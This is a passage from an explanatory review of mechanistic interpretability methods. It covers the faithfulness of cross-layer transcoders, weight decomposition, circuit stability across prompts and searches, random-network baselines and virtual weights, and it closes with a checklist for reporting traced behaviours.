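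There is no proven remedy yet. The researchers' preferred idea is to penalise each decoder vector separately, so that a feature writing to sixteen layers incurs sixteen times the penalty of writing to one. A reader who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active features were distributed among the layers. Another idea is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would prevent long jumps, but a feature could still skip a step within the window. Training would also take fewer resources, because a model with 80 layers and a window of five would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240.

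### How closely the two models respond to the same change

Ameisen and colleagues measured faithfulness more broadly by making the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, with attention frozen in both. They added random vectors or features' encoder vectors to the residual stream, or changed the activation of an earlier feature. At each later layer, they compared how far the two models' activations had moved from their normal values.

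One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared distance between them is 0.4 times the squared length of either one. So the replacement model seems to get the size of the response roughly right at this layer, and most of the error is in its direction.

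The replacement model's response to a disturbance matches the original model's less closely with every layer. Its direction becomes less accurate gradually, but its size can be badly wrong, especially with larger cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators are the cause, because normalisation limits how much a disturbance grows in the original model.

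Per-layer transcoders did about as well as CLTs. Their error was smaller after one layer but grew slightly faster. This is mild evidence against the idea that CLTs are generally much less faithful. But the most realistic of these tests changed features that the transcoder had learned, so it could not test a step that a CLT had skipped, because the CLT has no feature for that step.

The interventions in the published cases often succeed even though the two models diverge this quickly, partly because those tests are much less demanding. Ameisen and colleagues point out that they usually changed whole supernodes, checked only whether later groups rose or fell, and used the layer at which the effect was largest. A prediction that "Texas" will fall can be right even if the predicted changes in thousands of other directions are poor. The correlation of 0.72 between graph influence and ablation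 effects also came from patches covering just three layers. The graphs therefore predict the direction of a strong effect over a short distance more reliably than its exact size many layers later.

### A replication on a known mechanism

Researchers rarely know the true mechanism behind a language model's behaviour, but they partly know it for one task in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons that work together to do this, each promoting years after the first one and suppressing earlier years. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested whether a CLT with about 590,000 features would recover the same mechanism.

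The graph matched the earlier work in part. It led from the last digits of "1711" to features that promote large numbers, some of which are active before the larger number in many kinds of text. But when the researchers varied the starting year, the features behaved less like a comparison than the neurons had. One of the most influential features promotes years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even when the starting year is 90. Another has an effect only for starting years between 6 and 14, and a third only for 11. Goodfire notes that such narrow features look more like special-case lookups. Another feature, which promotes even years after odd ones and is active in phrases such as "pros and cons", has no clear counterpart in the earlier work.

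The CLT may still be faithful here. Olah distinguishes getting the mechanism wrong from describing the right one in an unnecessarily complicated way, and a set of narrow features could be a fragmented description of the real comparison. The study's design also favoured narrow features, because the researchers selected them from the graph of a single prompt, while the 2023 study combined many prompts. The researchers measured each feature's direct effect on the output separately, without interventions, so interactions between features could account for some of the difference. The result supports using a CLT to find relevant parts of a mechanism, but a reader of this one graph could easily have missed that the model compares two numbers.

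### Dividing the weights instead of replacing them

A more radical solution is to do without a substitute. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also from Goodfire, divide the model's own weight matrices into simple parts:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each part reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. Adding the remainder $\Delta$, which training keeps small, makes the sum exactly equal to the original matrix. Any selection of parts gives weights that the original architecture could have had, whereas a transcoder is a different and much wider network.

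For every token, a second network predicts which parts the model needs. Training requires the output to stay the same when the other parts are partly or completely switched off, in any combination. As in the stricter sufficiency test described earlier, an adversary searches for the combinations that damage the output most. Without this requirement, the method could create a separate part for each training example and reproduce every output perfectly while revealing nothing about the model, much like the lookup table in the toy CLT. The adversary prevents this by switching on the parts that belong to other examples, which ruins the output.

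Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 parts were in use, and each token needed 205 of them on average. They then traced why the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6% after "The princess lost". They searched for a small sufficient set twice, once with an ordinary keep-only test and once with the adversary.

| Set of parts | Probability of "her" with all other parts off | Probability with the adversary choosing |
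|---|---|---|
| 6 parts, found without the adversary | 89.5% | below 0.05% |
| 150 parts, found with the adversary | 100% | 44.3% |

The six parts form two sensible paths. One carries the princess's gender to the word "lost", and the other responds to the verb by promoting pronouns. They are sufficient in the ordinary sense, and even work for "The lady lost". But the small graph leaves out everything that stops the rest of the model from predicting something else, so it describes the main paths fairly well but the whole computation very poorly.

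A second example shows how an ordinary keep-only test can mislead. The model closes the bracket in "< u , v" with a probability of 54.7%, and the search with the adversary found a set of 158 parts behind this prediction. When the researchers removed the set's attention outputs in one layer, the keep-only test still gave a probability of nearly 100%, which suggests that those outputs don't matter. In the test with the adversary, the probability fell to about 2%, close to the 1.5% that resulted from removing the outputs from the original model.

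The method is not yet an alternative for large models. When the small model uses only the parts the method marks as needed, it predicts text about as well as it did after 9.4% of its training. A more persistent adversary can still break the decomposition, and Braun and colleagues don't know how resistant it should have to be. The division into parts shows which weights matter, but the arrows between the parts are still gradient-based approximations.

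### Checking for a skipped step

A researcher with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can start by counting the active features in each layer. If a layer has almost none, even though its neurons are clearly active and affect the output, the CLT has probably assigned that layer's computation to features in other layers. The researcher can then draw the same prompt's graph with per-layer transcoders. Both kinds of transcoder are already public for models such as Gemma-2-2B. An intermediate group of features that appears in only one of the graphs is worth testing, because the researcher can't tell from the disagreement alone which graph is right.

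The test has to target the suspected step in the original model, since the toy network showed that ablating the CLT's own features isn't enough. Cutting the connection between two layers, by removing the intermediate signal only from the later layer's input, also helps. The behaviour should largely survive if both layers merely add to the same signal, as in a chain of Copenhagen features, but fail if the later layer turns the signal into something new.

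The graph for the Dallas question contains a direct path from Dallas to "say Austin". A CLT could produce this path even if the model goes through Texas, by folding the Texas step into the later decoder vectors of a Dallas feature. Before treating the direct path as a second mechanism, a researcher should check whether it still appears in a per-layer graph, and then remove the Texas signal from the later layers' input.

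A prompt about an invented town can also help. If the prompt says the town is in Texas and asks for the capital of the town's state, the model can't have memorised a link from the town to Austin. A correct answer would show that the model can go through the state, though it might still take a shortcut for Dallas.

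## Checking the result across prompts, random feature sets and methods

An attribution graph of the Dallas question describes how one model answered one question. Most readers will want to know about the model's general behaviour, such as whether it usually finds a state's capital by identifying the state first. One graph isn't enough evidence for that, and a different set of features might also have passed the same tests.

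### From one prompt to many

Some features in a graph matter only for its prompt. The Dallas features should be inactive on a question about Savannah, while the "say a capital" features should be active on questions about either city. A researcher can build graphs for twenty or thirty such questions, keep the groups of features that recur, and test them on questions that weren't used to select them.

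A separate check is to paraphrase the prompt. If the features stop mattering when it becomes "Dallas is in a state whose capital is", they may depend more on the wording than on the geography. Because every node belongs to one token, the researcher has to decide which token in the new prompt corresponds to the old one. It is best to set a rule for this in advance, since choosing whichever token works best would make the test much easier to pass.

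The number of held-out prompts limits how precisely the effect of ablating a circuit can be measured. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) tests circuits for refusal on 64 held-out prompts. Ablating the circuit found by one procedure reduced refusals to 3.13% (two prompts), and ablating the circuit found by another reduced them to 6.25% (four prompts). The 95% confidence intervals, 0 to 7.81% and 1.56 to 12.5%, overlap substantially, so neither circuit is clearly more necessary than the other.

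In a smaller test, the researchers removed the refusal signal everywhere except in one circuit of 21,605 connections, and the model still refused 12 of 16 requests. The circuit can evidently preserve refusal, but 16 requests are too few to tell how reliably, since a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 48% to 93%.

### Random sets of the same size

Ablating 50 features may change a model's output somewhat, whichever features they are. To show that the selected ones are special, a researcher can repeat the test on $B$ random sets of the same size and count the number $k$ that do at least as well. The p-value, which is low if chance is a poor explanation, is

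$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this formula for a related test and points out that it is valid for any $B$. A small $B$ only limits how low the p-value can go. With 20 random sets the minimum is about 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and with 100 it is about 0.01.

The result depends heavily on where the random sets come from. Nearly all of a CLT's features are inactive on any one prompt, so ablating 50 drawn from the whole CLT would probably do nothing, and almost any selected set would have a larger effect. A fairer comparison uses random sets of features that are active on the prompt, with the same number in each layer as the selected set and similar activations. A researcher who also tests each of 55 nodes separately at the 0.05 level should expect two or three to pass even if none of them matters.

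### Six published circuits under strict tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied formal tests to six circuits from earlier research. Two came from tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. The other four were for continuing a repeated sequence (induction), identifying indirect objects, naming a later year, and completing a Python function's documentation. All six consisted of connections among attention heads and MLP layers.

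The researchers devised three strict tests. For equivalence, the circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the prompts. For independence, the scores of the model with the circuit ablated should be statistically independent of the intact model's scores. For minimality, removing any connection in the circuit should have a larger effect than removing one from a random path added as padding.

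| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect objects | fail | fail | fail |
| Later years | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence failures are weaker evidence against the circuits than they appear, because the test counts how often a circuit does worse than the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that scored slightly lower on every prompt would fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weak evidence, because it means only that the data showed no significant departure from the ideal. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a flawed circuit would pass.

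All four circuits did well compared with random ones. The circuits for indirect objects and later years matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections did. But about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit and 50% of those in the later-years circuit could be removed with little effect.

For the same two circuits, replacing activations throughout the model with values from a matched prompt did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. This odd result disappeared when the activations were set to zero instead. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from ablating a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

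### Repeating the search

Those tests took each circuit as given. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much a circuit changes when researchers repeat the search for it. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on tasks that involve identifying an indirect object, predicting a later year and making a verb agree with its subject. To imitate collecting different data, they drew 100 datasets at random from the original prompts, each repeating some prompts and leaving out others. They also tried new prompts of the same kind and, for two of the tasks, paraphrases.

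They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

| What changed | Average overlap $J$ | Prompts on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 15% |

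For two circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.561 means that they share about 72% of their connections.

Changing the search settings could have a much larger effect. For later years in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of the search produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. Yet the circuits disagreed with the model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts. For indirect objects the lowest overlap was 0.071, but this is less informative because the circuits, which had only six and nine connections, disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts. Two circuits that inaccurate have no particular reason to resemble each other.

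Some of the instability comes from differences between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With a fast gradient-based estimate, it often exceeded the mean. An attribution graph avoids some of this noise, because recomputing it for the same prompt and transcoder gives the same numbers. The useful checks are therefore to retrain the transcoder, change the prompt or change the pruning threshold.

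Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. Reporting this overlap would be useful, but a method can give consistent results that are wrong. For refusal, methods that rank a model's components very consistently can be among the worst at finding the components that control it.

### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

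Low overlap may not mean failure either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which the model sees a string of unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixture. They ran the search three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU-hours.

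Every circuit outperformed 100 random sets with the same number of connections. This was an easy test, because the random connections didn't have to form a complete path from the prompt to the output, and a signal can't get through without one. Shi and colleagues had built their random circuits from complete paths. The necessity results are more impressive, because ablating the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six.

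At first the circuits seemed specialised, because in every model two circuits for the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than two for different bands (0.385 versus 0.366 in the largest model).

To test whether this difference mattered, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the kind of words the added connections came from and by 0.733 on the others, or 97% as much. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by 0.010. In the smallest model, the gain on the other words was 81% as large as the gain on the original kind. Repeated searches on the same band also gave circuits that shared few connections but worked about equally well on each other's test data.

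To check that the tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token determines whether to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Six models learned both rules, and separate ablations indicated that these models relied on attention heads for copying and MLP layers for the table. The circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.211, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

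This is convincing evidence that different circuits can describe one mechanism, at least for a task as uniform as copying. But the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands reached 71.7% on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. In a second task, subject-verb agreement, the pattern reversed in four of the five models. Still, someone who had found only a common-word circuit would have an incomplete account of how the model copies rare words.

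The two studies interpret similar overlaps differently. Méloux and colleagues treat an unstable circuit as an unreliable estimate. By their standard, none of the Pythia models has stable circuits, since the average overlap between repeated searches ranges from 0.385 to 0.795. Bayat Makou and colleagues interpret the differing circuits as many valid versions of the same thing.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the search methods. Méloux and colleagues used gradient-based scores, while Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly removed connections one at a time and checked the output. When the latter group tried a gradient-based search with the same number of connections, its circuits reached only 2 to 15% accuracy in the four larger models. Circuits this inaccurate may well differ in ways that matter. Researchers therefore need to both measure the overlap between circuits and test each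 circuit on the other's prompts.

When testing a circuit, researchers often keep all the outgoing connections of a selected component, including those the search rejected. In the largest model, doing this for the connections common to all conditions raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. Keeping a feature active along with everything it affects is a similar shortcut, so a good score on that test is weak evidence for the particular arrows drawn from the feature. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether circuits made of features vary as much as circuits made of heads and MLP layers.

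### When several sets are each sufficient

Even with infinite data and a perfect search, the answer might not be unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with an OR case, in which units A and B each copy the input and either is enough to turn the output on. Intervening on the units helps, but preferring the smallest sufficient circuit doesn't, because A and B are equally small and play identical roles.

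| What is left running | Input 1 | Input 0 | Input 0, A forced on | Input 0, B forced on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units matches the model in every column. We know which units to force on in this example, but a researcher who has found only the path through Texas in a language model may have no reason to look for a second one.

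Refusal is a real example of non-uniqueness. Different attribution methods select largely disjoint sets of components, and each set is enough to make a model refuse requests involving hate or crime, while random components from the same layers are not. The random comparison therefore gives no reason to prefer one set. But none of the sets is the only mechanism of refusal, and someone who disabled just one might wrongly expect refusals to stop. When the evidence fits several sets, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of an arbitrary one.

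### Explanations for random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. The paper argues that interpretability has similar problems, and cites studies in which sparse autoencoders and circuit searches produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

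In one experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise positive and negative film reviews from the activations of BERT, an older language model. They did the same with 100 copies of BERT whose weights they had randomised. The classifiers did far better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but their results at each layer were statistically indistinguishable from those for the random copies. A random network still passes on information about which words a text contains, and that can be enough to guess the sentiment. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only classifiers using BERT's middle layers did better than those using the random copies.

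The proposed remedy is to run the whole method on randomised networks and calculate a p-value with the formula above, where $k$ is now the number of random networks whose explanations score at least as well. Researchers can use much less compute by randomising one block of layers or rotating the activations at a single layer instead. They should report which randomisation they used, because it affects what the test can show.

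The full version of this check is difficult for attribution graphs because every random network would need its own transcoder, and none of them would output "Austin". Drori's search for a circuit that performs a nonsense task is a more practical template. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. That exemption would cover drawing a graph to see what is in it, but not making a claim about the model based on the graph.

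A comparison with random networks also can't show that an explanation is the only valid one. If a trained model has two real routes to an answer, an explanation based on either route could pass the comparison.

### Why the weights don't settle the matter

One way to avoid the problems with prompts is to use virtual weights, which are the same on every text. A virtual weight is the product of one feature's decoder vector and a later feature's encoder vector. But the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so the features' vectors can't all be at right angles. Two unrelated features can therefore have a large virtual weight by accident. This is called interference. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connect features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

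One way to reduce interference is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the first feature is when the second is active. A weight of 5 between features that never occur together then counts as 0, while a weight of 1 counts as 3 if the first feature averages 3 whenever the second is active. This co-activation weighting makes the result depend on a sample of text again. It also doesn't show whether the connection affects the output or improves the model's predictions.

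Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters and calculated all of its roughly 331 million virtual weights. They measured each weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the output. For a sample of the weights, they also measured helpfulness, which is how much worse the model predicts text without the weight.

When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", the last token it has read is "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight can only do harm, but its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, both sensible continuations.

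The largest weights sometimes made sense without any sorting, as they did for a feature that responds to Chinese text. Filtering by effectiveness did not always remove the harmful weights. For a feature that responds to the ends of French words, the more effective weights still included both helpful and harmful ones.

Another feature is active on line breaks in computer code. It responds mainly to code-related words through attention, and negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep it from firing on those tokens. Its largest positive inputs come from token positions, but an opposite input through attention almost cancels them, so someone who read only those positive weights would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position. Turner and colleagues had to run the model on real text to work this out.

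Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, far more than the original model has. Nearly half of the sampled weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues suspect that better units would help more than better filtering.

Attribution graphs leave out connections between features that aren't active together, which was the original reason for drawing them one prompt at a time. They can still include interference between features that are active together. An edge can therefore be exact, and contribute to the output on a given prompt, even though the model would predict text better without the connection. Finding out whether the connection is generally useful requires tests on further prompts.

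### What a report of a traced behaviour should state

- The model, the transcoders or neurons used as units, the output traced, and the pruning thresholds.
- How many prompts the researchers tried, and how many gave a graph they could interpret.
- Which prompts they used to choose the features, and which separate prompts and paraphrases they used to test them.
- The necessity and sufficiency scores, with their spread across prompts, the replacement values, the layers edited, and whether attention and error terms stayed fixed.
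- How many random sets they compared, where those sets came from, and how many did as well.
- How much the features changed with another transcoder or search, and whether each version worked on the other's prompts.
- Any other sets that passed the same tests, or a statement that nobody looked for them.
- How much of the influence on the output came from error nodes, and whether anyone checked for effects on attention and for suppressed features.
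- Whether the claim is about one prompt or a kind of prompt, and whether it is that the features can produce the behaviour, that the model needs them, or that they are how it normally works.
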